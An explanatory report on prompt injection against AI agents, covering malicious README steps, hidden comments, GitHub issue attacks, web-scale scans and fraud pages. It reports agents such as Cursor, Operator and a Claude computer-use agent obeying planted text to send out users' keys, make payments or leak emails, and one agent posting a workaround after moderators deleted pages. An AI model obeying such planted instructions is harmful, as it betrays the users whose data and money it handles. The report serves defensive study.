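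Here, the third-party text was on a public wiki, and agents wrote it for each other. They went there to exchange information, so no outside attacker hijacked them. The case still shows that text can circulate among agents for weeks on an open wiki that hardly anyone patrols. When DseWiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page.

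## GitHub README files as a route

Suppose a developer is building an app that shows ferry times to walkers on the coastal footpath, and asks a coding agent to install a timetable program from GitHub. The agent downloads the repository, opens the README and follows the installation steps. The risk here differs from that of a false ferry listing on Wikipedia, which could leave a walker stranded. The agent runs commands on the developer's own computer, so a false step in the README could give a stranger the developer's passwords.

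### Why an agent follows a README

A README typically lists the other software a project needs and gives the commands that install and start it. Coding agents, like programmers, read the README first because the code seldom shows how to install the project, and working that out from dozens of files takes time and tokens.

README files are the hardest case for separating data from instructions because they consist largely of instructions. A model could learn to distrust any instructions it finds in an encyclopedia article. But if a developer asks an agent to install a project and the agent treats every step in the README as information, it can describe the installation but not perform it. The agent has to judge whether each step belongs to the task.

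Attackers can write malicious README steps that look like ordinary setup, such as one that appears to synchronise files or upload configuration data (Help Net Security, *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*, 2026). These steps are hard to tell from legitimate ones because many honest projects also ask users to download a script from an unfamiliar server and run it, which is how a lot of malware gets installed. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem the "Trusted Executor Dilemma". An agent that distrusted all project documentation would be safer but much less useful for setting up projects.

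Many repositories also contain instruction files for coding agents, which often load them automatically. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites Galster and colleagues' finding that 90.6% of repositories set up for AI coding tools include such files. They are useful in a developer's own project, but a developer who downloads a stranger's repository also gets the stranger's instruction files.

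### The page a person sees and the file an agent reads

GitHub's website displays a README as a page rendered from a Markdown source file. The source can contain comments, which GitHub leaves out of the page. A developer who checks the README in a browser doesn't see them, but an agent that downloads the repository receives them in the source file. Coding agents routinely work from source files, so hidden text in a README normally reaches the model, unlike most hidden notes on Wikipedia.

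In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how often people take advantage of this. They scanned the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars (roughly GitHub's version of likes). About 5% contained hidden text, nearly all of it harmless, such as notes to other editors. A language model picked out candidates and the researchers checked them by hand, finding text aimed at AI agents in 107 repositories. In 80 of these, the text was meant to benefit the project by influencing what agents did or wrote, for instance with instructions to load its documentation. In 23, it contained restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves.

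Only four repositories contained attacks, and two of those were renamed copies of the others. One README told language models to buy the project's digital tokens, and the project's lead developer had added the text. The other told coding agents to run a long sequence of downloads and model training without asking the user to confirm. Nakibly and Babo count any text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, whatever the writer's motive, so the second README may have been a careless attempt at convenience.

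Attackers might prefer obscure repositories, so the researchers also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026. They found no attacks.

These counts cover only text that people can't see, so they would exclude a visible malicious installation step. An attacker has little reason to hide such a step, because a developer who has an agent do the installation may never open the README.

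### Demonstrations on Operator and Cursor

Greshake and colleagues tested planted instructions on a code-completion tool in 2023, but later demonstrations used agents that could act by themselves. In February 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to take over Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, which was then in preview. His post *ChatGPT Operator*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes instructions planted in a GitHub issue, which is a public message to a project's maintainers. When he asked Operator to look into the issue, it followed a link in it, opened the user's account page on another site, copied a private email address, and typed it into a page that Rehberger controlled. A similar attack obtained an address and phone number from a Booking.com account.

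The user had to be logged in to the other site, but didn't have to approve anything. Operator often asked for confirmation before submitting a form, so Rehberger's attempts to make it change account settings generally failed. It rarely asked before typing text. He reported the attacks to OpenAI about three weeks before publishing, and they stopped working about two weeks after his report. He couldn't tell what OpenAI had changed.

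On 31 July 2025, Schulz, Yeung and Bonner of the security company HiddenLayer published *How Hidden Prompt Injections Can Hijack AI Code Assistants Like Cursor*, which describes two attacks on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In the first, a project's README contained a hidden comment. The user looked at the project on GitHub, saw nothing odd, and asked Cursor to download it and help set it up. After reading the README, Cursor searched the user's files for a secret key to an OpenAI account and sent it to an outside server.

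This attack worked best with Auto-Run, a mode in which Cursor runs commands without asking. The mode is off by default, and Cursor shows a warning when a user turns it on. The user in the demonstration had blocked the program that sent the key, but a bug in Cursor's check let the command through.

The second attack worked with Auto-Run off. Cursor let the agent use some tools without asking the user because each seemed harmless alone. The planted instructions made the agent combine two of these tools to read the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and send it out. The researchers left these instructions visible in the README. Cursor fixed the reported vulnerabilities in version 1.3 before the researchers published their findings.

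The fix didn't end attacks on Cursor. On 27 May 2026, 0DIN, an AI security team at Mozilla, described another in *Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README* (Odson and Morris, 2026). In this attack, a user gives Cursor the link to a public repository. The repository's README leads the agent through steps that end with one of the user's secret keys in the attacker's server log.

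Cursor normally needs the user's approval before it runs a new kind of command, and the user can approve it once or always. The 0DIN attack worked only if the user had already chosen "always" for a kind of command so broad that it covered almost anything the agent might run. Odson and Morris think many users have done this, because approving each small command defeats the purpose of an agent, but they give no figures. They report no response from Cursor. They think the attack doesn't depend on any single bug that the company could patch, although narrower permissions would have stopped this version.

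HiddenLayer and 0DIN both sell products that detect such attacks, and neither reports how often its demonstration failed. Their demonstrations show that an attack was possible under the stated permissions, but not how likely it is to work on another user.

Later demonstrations relied less on the README's text. In June 2026, 0DIN used a repository with no obvious malicious content, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*. Routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch and run a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. A scan of the repository could easily have missed the attack because the program was stored elsewhere.

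Even asking an AI agent to check whether a project is safe can expose the user to attack. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which the user only asked an agent to assess the code of an outside library. Instructions spread across the library's files let the attacker run code on the user's machine. This is a problem for developers because AI companies promote such assessments as a way to find security problems.

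### The study behind the 85% figure

News reports often say that README instructions make AI agents leak data in up to 85% of cases. The figure comes from Kao and colleagues, who collected 500 real READMEs from repositories with at least ten stars, evenly divided among five programming languages. One researcher inserted a malicious step into the setup or requirements section of each README, and two others checked that it looked plausible there.

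The agent was Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It could use a terminal, read local files and connect to the internet. For each experiment, the researchers drew 200 of the 500 READMEs at random, repeated the draw three times and averaged the results. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent sent the private file to an outside server that they ran. Refusing or sending the wrong file counted as a failed attack.

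The 85% is therefore a strict measure of real data theft, but it is also a best case for the attacker. It is the highest success rate among the main experiments, every README in the attack tests was malicious, and the agent had all the access it needed. The success rate varied little with the step's position in the README or the project's programming language, but it varied greatly with what the step asked for. In a breakdown with seven trials per condition, most requests to copy or upload the file succeeded, while requests to email it succeeded once or twice in seven.

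A few of those seven-trial conditions reached 100%, which is consistent with a true rate of 85%. At that rate, all seven trials would succeed about one time in three.

Only one agent sent any data, so headlines about "AI agents" in the plural overstate the result. Kao and colleagues tested three others, and all three tried to follow the instructions. OpenDevin, an open-source agent, found the right file and tried to send it, but its sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, blocked the outgoing connection. The researchers call this a gap in capability rather than a security feature, though for the user it still prevented the theft.

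The researchers also tested four models in a simulation: Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, a smaller OpenAI model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack counted as successful if the model called a function that would have leaked data, even though no data could leave the simulation. Success rates ranged from 46% to 79%. They can't be compared directly with the 85% because they count attempted leaks.

Fifteen people, mostly students with technical backgrounds at a European university, each reviewed three of the altered READMEs. None identified the planted step as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews, they reported nothing abnormal. In 18 they complained only about grammar or odd phrasing, and in three they felt vaguely uneasy.

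The task given to the reviewers explains much of this. The researchers asked them to find sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing to make the README clearer, and deliberately didn't mention security. The 0% detection rate shows that people proofreading a README are unlikely to notice an attack by chance, but it is weak evidence of what a maintainer would notice when checking a stranger's contribution for malware. The reviewers could also see the planted text, which was "hidden" only in the sense that it resembled ordinary setup steps.

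Kao and colleagues then tested whether a set of scanners called LLM Guard and several language models could detect the altered files. They asked the language models only whether a README was safe.

| Detector | Harmless READMEs flagged | Malicious READMEs flagged | READMEs flagged when the attack was on a linked page |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, code scanner | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| LLM Guard, prompt-injection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
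| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The two scanners are useless here because they flag harmless and malicious files equally often. The code scanner reacts to commands, and nearly every README contains some. GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of the attacks in the README itself with no false positives, although the researchers conclude that language models consistently miss most attacks. All the models did badly when the attack was on a linked page, perhaps because they never saw that page. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so the sample may have been very small.

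The task a user sets also affects how often attacks succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories with malicious content in files other than the README. Attacks succeeded 44.7% of the time when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, and 29.6% when the user asked it to prepare the project for use. Agents raised an alarm in 8.2% of the testing cases and 30.9% of the preparation cases. In one matched pair, the agent inspected the setup file but treated a test file as code to run. The two tasks led the agent to different files, so the location of the malicious content may explain some of the difference.

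### Issues, pull requests and comments

A project's maintainers write its README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there harms the visitors. Outsiders write most issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), and the maintainers' own agents read them. An attacker using this route doesn't need to create a convincing project or persuade anyone to install it, because anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue on most public projects.

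Many projects run these agents through GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job when something happens in a repository. When someone opens an issue, for example, a job may use an AI agent to label it. The job often has access to secret keys and permission to change the repository, so an attacker who controls the agent may gain both.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack of this kind called "Comment and Control", which he developed with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The researchers put instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments. The agents ran commands, found secret keys and in some cases published them on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them.

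The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically, so their victims didn't have to do anything after setting them up. With GitHub's Copilot agent, someone first had to assign the attacker's issue to it. All three companies confirmed the findings, but they responded differently:

- Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid $100 and blocked one of the tools that the attack had used.
- Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions.
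- GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known limitation of the design.

Guan argues that these changes leave the main weakness in place, since the agents still read text from strangers while they have access to powerful tools and secret keys. He believes the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different text, but he didn't try to bypass the fix.

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from 2026, for real attempts. They found 2,281 with hidden text aimed at AI agents. Of these, 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. Two thirds of the 2,281 came from projects using hidden comments to coordinate their own agents, for example to stop two agents from working on the same issue.

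The attacks are rare, but many were carefully aimed. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed an agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output settings. The attackers must have read the project's configuration first. Nineteen were on projects belonging to six large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The most common aim was to steal secret keys. By contrast, one account posted the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on it to give the account's projects stars.

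Security researchers may have created some of the 43 to test a system. Six sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove an attack works, but Nakibly and Babo count these six because the services can also receive real secrets.

Attacks tend to last much longer on GitHub than bad edits do on Wikipedia. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the text. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete it, so an agent can still read it months later.

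To test whether the attacks could work, the researchers replayed all 43 on five current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model acted as the targeted agent, with imitation tools that did nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, at least partly followed the attacks' instructions in eight cases (19%). The other four never did. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which stops the attack but also leaves the issue unlabelled.

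Luna's result matters even though it was only one of five models, because projects are likely to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue. However, the test gave each model only one attempt at each attack and didn't reproduce the projects' own instructions and defences. It also provides little evidence about READMEs. Most of the 43 attacks openly tried to redirect an agent, which current models seem to detect, whereas the steps in Kao and colleagues' READMEs looked like part of the agent's task. Nobody appears to have repeated the 85% experiment on the latest models.

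### Malicious repositories that AI search recommended

The best-documented real incident involved fake installers for an AI agent, not a hijacked AI system. In early 2026, many people wanted to install OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and use its owner's email. Malwarebytes' *Beware of fake OpenClaw installers, even if Bing points you to GitHub* (2026) warned that attackers were publishing fake installers on GitHub. Huntress, the security company that investigated, found in *Malware, from the Outside!* that the repositories had been online between 2 and 10 February.

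One user searched Bing for the Windows version of OpenClaw. Bing's AI suggestion linked to a newly created repository, and the user downloaded and ran the installer. It installed several programs that steal passwords and other data, and one that let criminals send their internet traffic through the user's computer. Huntress received an alert about the infection on 9 February and reported the repositories to GitHub, which removed them within eight hours. A similar repository appeared the day after the original came down.

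The repository's visible code came largely from a legitimate project by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the malware was in a separate download. Even an assistant that had read all the code might have found nothing wrong, although the account had almost no history and the installation command for Mac computers led to an unrelated repository. Huntress observed Bing recommending the malware and concludes that hosting it on GitHub was enough to cause this, but didn't test that explanation.

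The incident resembles a planted false claim more than a prompt injection, because Bing's AI repeated a stranger's claim to offer OpenClaw and a person acted on it. In July 2026, Alexander Antipov of the Russian site SecurityLab reported further cases that followed the same pattern, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had begun suggesting malicious GitHub repositories. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ на службе хакеров*, says the attackers disguised themselves successfully by using real people's names and fake stars.

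In October, the security company Island described 88 repositories that spread malware through other software they depended on. Neely (2026) explains in *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* that the attackers had kept the projects working and invented a development history for them. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT for the best tools to connect with Shopify, the online shop platform, one of the 88 appeared among its top recommendations. Google's AI Overview also showed it. The campaign was real, but the researchers asked the question themselves, so the result doesn't show that a recommendation led to an infection. Island couldn't say which signal had led the assistants to include the repository, or whether the attackers had tried to influence AI.

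A case from the same month more closely resembles the attacks researchers had demonstrated. The security company AIR Security found a fake starter kit on GitHub for building apps on Solana, a cryptocurrency network. Antipov (2026), in *Никаких эксплойтов, только README*, reports that the repository had 286 stars and came first in search results. When a developer asked an agent to build a Solana app, the agent would look for a template, open this repository and read its README. Following the README's setup instructions installed a genuine remote-support program with its notifications turned off, which gave the attackers control of the computer.

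A developer who let the agent choose software and run commands might never have seen the dangerous step. But AIR Security presented no confirmed thefts or known victims, and its account of the agent's behaviour describes only how the trap would work. A person in a hurry would also have fallen for the same instructions. A similar installer had circulated in 2025 in fake material about TradingView, a site for investors. The attackers may have adapted an old trick for AI agents or simply reused it.

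### What GitHub and the toolmakers have changed

GitHub's website warns people who open a file that contains certain kinds of invisible characters. Researchers have often used such characters in demonstrations, but attackers on GitHub rarely seem to. Nakibly and Babo found invisible characters in 1,777 of the two million READMEs and decoded them all. Nearly all were harmless, such as parts of emoji or of Persian spelling. Only one README had a hidden instruction for agents reading it, which was to praise a contributor's work. Because the warning appears on the website, it can help a person but not an agent that has already downloaded the file.

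GitHub also removes styling that could hide text in a README. Other sites that display the same file, such as software registries, may keep that styling, so text that is visible on GitHub could be hidden there. Neither measure affects hidden comments, which contain the text aimed at agents in 105 of the 107 READMEs that have such text.

Removing hidden comments before the agent reads them would have stopped every attack that worked in Nakibly and Babo's replay. They found one platform that already does this. But projects also use hidden comments to guide and coordinate their own agents, so the researchers suggest that platforms remove only those written by people outside the project. This seems sensible for issues and pull requests, but it wouldn't protect someone who installs a malicious project, since its owner wrote the README. It also wouldn't remove instructions in plain view.

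Some coding tools, including Claude Code and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, ask whether the user trusts a folder before working normally in it. This gives a developer a chance to stop before an agent acts on a stranger's files. But the question comes when the developer knows least about the project and has already decided to install it. Someone who downloaded the timetable program because an AI search assistant recommended it will probably say yes.

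## Instructions planted on search-indexed pages

Site owners can plant instructions on their own pages without getting past Wikipedia's patrollers or persuading a developer to install anything. The owner of the footpath page, for example, can address AI readers in the visible text, in parts of the source that visitors never see, or in the headers that the server sends before the page. In 2026, several research groups published searches of the web that show how many site owners do this and what they ask for.

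### Eight pages in a million

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who also ran the comparison of page formats. They processed 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million sites, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They took phrases from earlier research and security reports, then added variants with other verbs and nouns.

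The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped matches with the same wording and surroundings, and two reviewers judged whether the text gave an AI system an instruction or only discussed one. This left 12,075 injections, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages across 285 sites.

That is about one page in 124,000, or one site in 87,000. An assistant could meet injections more or less often than that, because it chooses pages to suit a question rather than at random, and the rate varies by subject. Even among fairly popular sites, the rate was higher for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services, and lower for banking and air travel.

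The researchers accepted any match in a header without review, because they saw no ordinary reason for such a phrase to be there. This rule is sensible, but at least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections were in headers, which an assistant that reads only extracted text never receives.

The number of pages with instructions for AI systems must be higher than the count. The phrase list would miss most instructions in other languages, in disguised text or in unfamiliar words. It would probably have missed the request for a kind word about otters, because that request contains no instruction to disregard anything. The search also didn't cover text inside images, and Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login. A site that uses cloaking could have shown the crawler a clean page and shown its instructions only to AI agents.

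A careful attacker is more likely than a prankster to use new wording or cloaking, so the scan is better at counting crude injections than dangerous ones. The list of search phrases also partly explains why 99% of the injections include an instruction to drop the model's current task, because many of the phrases are such instructions.

### What the instructions ask for

To collect more examples, Khodayari and colleagues added records from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They retrieved only records that matched their phrases, so these additions can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The additions brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. The researchers then sorted the injections by aim, counting some under more than one.

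| Aim | What the text typically asks for | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Nonsense or endless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | No reuse of personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Bot detection | A telltale phrase or action that reveals an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | A new task with no obvious purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation manipulation | Praise, citations or good reviews | 1,521 | 139 |
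| Data theft | Secret keys or the developer's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive text consists of requests for junk, such as random numbers or one word repeated millions of times. Only 157 injections contain commands, for example to delete files or a database. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine are requests for the developer's instructions and four are requests for secrets. Among the injections that manipulate reputation, 48 promote a single job candidate.

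A few authors wrote many of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections with nearly identical wording into templates and found that 54 templates cover 95% of the collection. Five of the ten most common templates came from only one or two sites each. Those sites, at most six in all, produced 4,274 injections, or 28% of the total. By contrast, one template appears on 1,018 sites, about half of those in the study, and almost always on one page per site. Those sites presumably share an operator or a piece of software.

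With reuse on this scale, the number of injections is a poor guide to how many people are involved. For example, the 541 injections instructing the model to treat a page as the authoritative source on its subject are all on one site.

Many of the injections had been online for a long time. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, as did 93% of those from three months earlier. Bad edits to Wikipedia often last only minutes, but on an independent site only the owner can undo the change.

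These figures overstate how long a typical injection lasts, because they cover only pages that still had one in October 2025 and miss injections removed before then. The researchers found more turnover when they tracked injections forward in time. By January 2026, 34% of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements had gone, in some cases because a job listing had expired.

### Site owners defending their pages

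Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6% came from people who publish their own content on a larger site, such as an employer posting a job. The remaining 1.8%, or 220 injections, came from comments and similar posts by users.

The share for comments depends on whether one counts sites or injections. Comments and similar posts were the source on 81 of the 285 sites (28%), so among sites with an injection, it isn't rare for a stranger to have put one there. But a randomly chosen injection is much more likely to be the site owner's work, because an operator can send the same text with every page by changing one server setting, while a commenter has to post on each page separately. Often the owner is trying to control what AI systems do with the site.

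Site owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and AI agents don't always comply, so some owners put instructions for the model on the pages themselves. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,141 injections on 1,501 sites meant to stop the reuse of personal information, and 2,051 on 357 sites about copyright. One page contains an instruction for AI models to stream a song billions of times instead of learning from it.

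Bot detection works differently, because it succeeds if the AI system obeys. An employer might add a line to a job advertisement asking any AI that writes an application to begin it with an odd phrase. A human applicant would ignore the line, so an application with the phrase probably came from a bot. A smaller group of injections set a trap by asking the agent to contact a particular address, where the owner can record the visit.

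The researchers class requests for junk output as offensive, but a site owner who wants to spoil a scraper's data also has good reason to make them. Of the 2,042 sites, 1,864 had disruptive text and 1,795 had data-protection text, so at least 1,617 had both. Much of the disruption is therefore probably self-defence, and some of it is probably humour.

Planting such instructions is a poor defence, since models followed similar ones in at most 3.9% of runs in the page-format experiment. It can also harm the wrong reader, because a crawler collecting training data and an assistant helping a user may receive the same text. If the footpath page asked AI readers for random numbers, a walker who wanted a summary could get the numbers, while the company that scraped the page might never notice. Khodayari and colleagues think sites need an enforceable, machine-readable way to state what AI systems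 may do with their content.

Most messages to AI agents don't try to hijack them. In October, Andrews (2026) reported in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* that the security company Signals Corps had scanned headers from 217 million archived web responses. The scan found 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. A week later, the company reported on llms.txt, a file in which a site can describe itself to language models. It read the responses of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts. Neither scan identified a victim, because both counted text that sites had published and could not show whether any agent obeyed it.

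### Google's repeated scan

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It first looked for well-known injection phrases. Its Gemini model then assessed the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the document, and people reviewed the results. Google needed the later stages because most of the initial matches were harmless, many of them in research papers and articles about security.

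Google sorted what remained into six groups. Some site owners were playing pranks, such as asking assistants to change their tone. Others wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context, which Google considers benign. A third group promoted a business over its competitors, sometimes with text that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. A fourth tried to keep AI agents away, and one site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

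Google calls only the last two groups, data theft and destruction, malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and its example was a site owner's experiment. The destructive instructions were for the agent to delete the user's files, but Google thinks they were unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, they would triple in a year. But Google gave no absolute count, so readers can't tell whether the rise was more like 25 cases to 33, which could easily be chance, or 2,500 to 3,300, which would be hard to dismiss.

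The numbers may be small, judging by Khodayari and colleagues' data. Their nearest equivalents to Google's malicious categories are data theft and injected commands, which total at most 170 injections across their three sources. If Google started from a similar figure, a 32% rise would be about 54 injections, and one site owner could add that many by editing a page template. The two teams used different definitions, so this is only a rough guide.

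### Cases from security companies

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes thirteen cases of instructions planted on web pages. The most elaborate is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with fake customer comments and hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page. Four other pages are designed to make an agent buy running shoes, make a donation, take out a subscription or send someone $5,000.

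The report documents no victims. In a heading, Unit 42 calls the glasses page the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review, but it writes below that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker. The team rates each case by what the page's author intended, because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed. A page could therefore receive the highest rating without having affected any agent.

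The most common aims in Unit 42's data were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI moderation (9.5%). These shares would match six, three and two cases out of 21, so they may be based on very few pages. The order is similar in the larger scans, with irrelevant output first.

In a visible note near the top of its own article, Unit 42 asks AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. The note serves the reader's interests, but a program that scans for instructions to AI systems could easily flag it.

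Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found. Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and a real-world action follows. The article documents the text on each page, but it shows no agent that acted on the text and no victim. One of the ten, the page with the request for $5,000, is also in Unit 42's list.

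Some of Sewani's examples look less criminal than the article suggests. One site owner wants AI summaries to credit him by name and to mention cows repeatedly. Another page claims that the copyright holder has forbidden the assistant to answer, and asks for a poem about corn instead. A third page asks for a secret key, which would be serious, but it also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

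Sewani thinks the same wording on different sites points to organised tools, but it could equally mean that people copy a joke they saw elsewhere. Khodayari and colleagues had far more examples of reuse and say their data do not show coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint findings and reported that neither team had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

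Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) contains the clearest examples of fraud. In the first of two campaigns, a site posed as documentation for a Python package. The attacker filled it with search terms so that it would rank well in searches for help installing the package. In text hidden from visitors, the attacker told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, which was fake.

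This page had a much better chance of reaching an agent than most of those in the scans. It targeted an obscure query that few other pages answered, and its instruction looked like a step in the user's task. It also offered human visitors the same ways to pay, so it could have made money without fooling any agents. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for. Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks.

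The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to tell AI systems that the imitation was the official site and should come first in answers about DeBank. Both the false claim and the instruction promote the imitation, so a model could do harm if it treated the false claim as true, even without following the instruction.

Zscaler tested both sites on 26 models. For the first site, it built an agent that could browse and make payments without a spending limit, though no real money was involved. Four models paid, two from Meta's Llama family and two of Google's Gemini models. For the second site, it asked the models which sites were trustworthy sources for DeBank. None accepted the fake when they also had the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when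 it was the only page available.

Zscaler says that these results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but it obtained them in its own laboratory and identified no agent that had paid the attackers. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, goes further and states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support that claim, which appears in a summary written by an AI system.

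### Tests on products that people use

Researchers have shown that a web page can take over an agent in a real product. In 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. The user asked only for a summary of a Reddit page, but a comment on the page led Comet to find the user's email address and a one-time login code, then post both where the attacker could read them. Rehberger's attack on Operator had a similar result.

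Like the attacks on coding agents, these demonstrations show that the harm is possible but not how often it happens. Unit 42, which cites Brave's report, says that researchers have demonstrated severe attacks, while most earlier real-world cases involved more limited manipulation.

A test with one fixed page gives a better idea of how ordinary assistants behave. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports such a test, run on 10 and 11 June 2026. The testers published product pages for a pair of earbuds, each with a hidden instruction. The pages were identical except for a code that identified the assistant. The testers gave each of twelve consumer assistants the address of one page and asked what a buyer should know. One assistant obeyed the instruction, and three warned the user about it.

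So most of the assistants ignored the instruction without mentioning it. That protects the user from this instruction but gives them no reason to distrust the rest of the page. The test is too small to rank the products, and it did not cover the search stage because the testers supplied the addresses themselves.

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a test that relied on AI agents visiting on their own. For 11 days in April, pages on a researcher's personal website carried an invisible instruction for them to contact an address on the site and give their names. The site logged 48 outside requests. Eleven included the code that identified the instruction, but none of those gave a real name, so no visitor carried out the whole instruction.

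Even the 11 partial responses are doubtful. The write-up says that crawlers from OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu followed the instruction, but the code was part of the address, so a simple crawler that collects every address it finds would have sent it too. At least one request still contained the placeholder for the agent's name, as one would expect if a program copied the address without interpreting the sentence around it.

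The experiment ended when an unknown person reported the hidden text to the site's hosting company as a policy violation. Outsiders can get an injection removed from an independent site this way, but only if someone notices the hidden text.

### Pranks, self-defence and some fraud

Most of the instructions the scans counted were pranks or publishers' attempts at self-defence. These can still harm a user who asks for a summary and gets nonsense, but they usually weren't meant to steal the user's money or passwords. Security companies also reported a few pages that apparently were written for that purpose.

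The lack of known victims supports this reading, but less strongly than it might seem, because an agent may leak a secret key without its user noticing. The best evidence of a successful attack would be in the records of the companies that run the agents, which a search of public pages cannot replace. Such searches are also least likely to find the most careful attackers.

Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more with a user's accounts and attackers can use AI to automate their own work. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. Khodayari and colleagues expect attackers to move from today's fixed text to text tailored to particular agents. These predictions are reasonable, but the only growth measured so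 far is the 32% increase that Google reported without giving a base figure.

Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler all sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injection in web pages is "not yet a dominant threat" but deserves attention, partly because even a low success rate matters when the text stays online and many agents read it. A fraudster asking for $3 could profit even if only one agent in a hundred paid.

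The first campaign Zscaler described is the strongest evidence that someone is already attempting serious attacks, because a prankster has little reason to fill a page with search terms or build a payment form that hands out fake keys. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. One of those sites was the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had described four months earlier as a separate case.

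## False claims planted for AI search to repeat

If a web page about a footpath falsely lists an evening ferry from a small beach, an AI search assistant may repeat the claim as fact, even if the page contains no instructions. The other search results don't mention a ferry, so nothing in the model's input contradicts the claim, and the model's training data probably includes nothing about boats from that beach. A filter that looks for injected instructions wouldn't catch the page, because a false timetable reads just like a true one.

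The evening ferry is a data void, a topic with few reliable pages. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers first used the term for search engines, and that it also fits chatbots that depend on them. A void makes it easier for an unknown page to rank and leaves the assistant with little to check the page against. On a popular subject, the assistant would usually retrieve other pages that contradict it.

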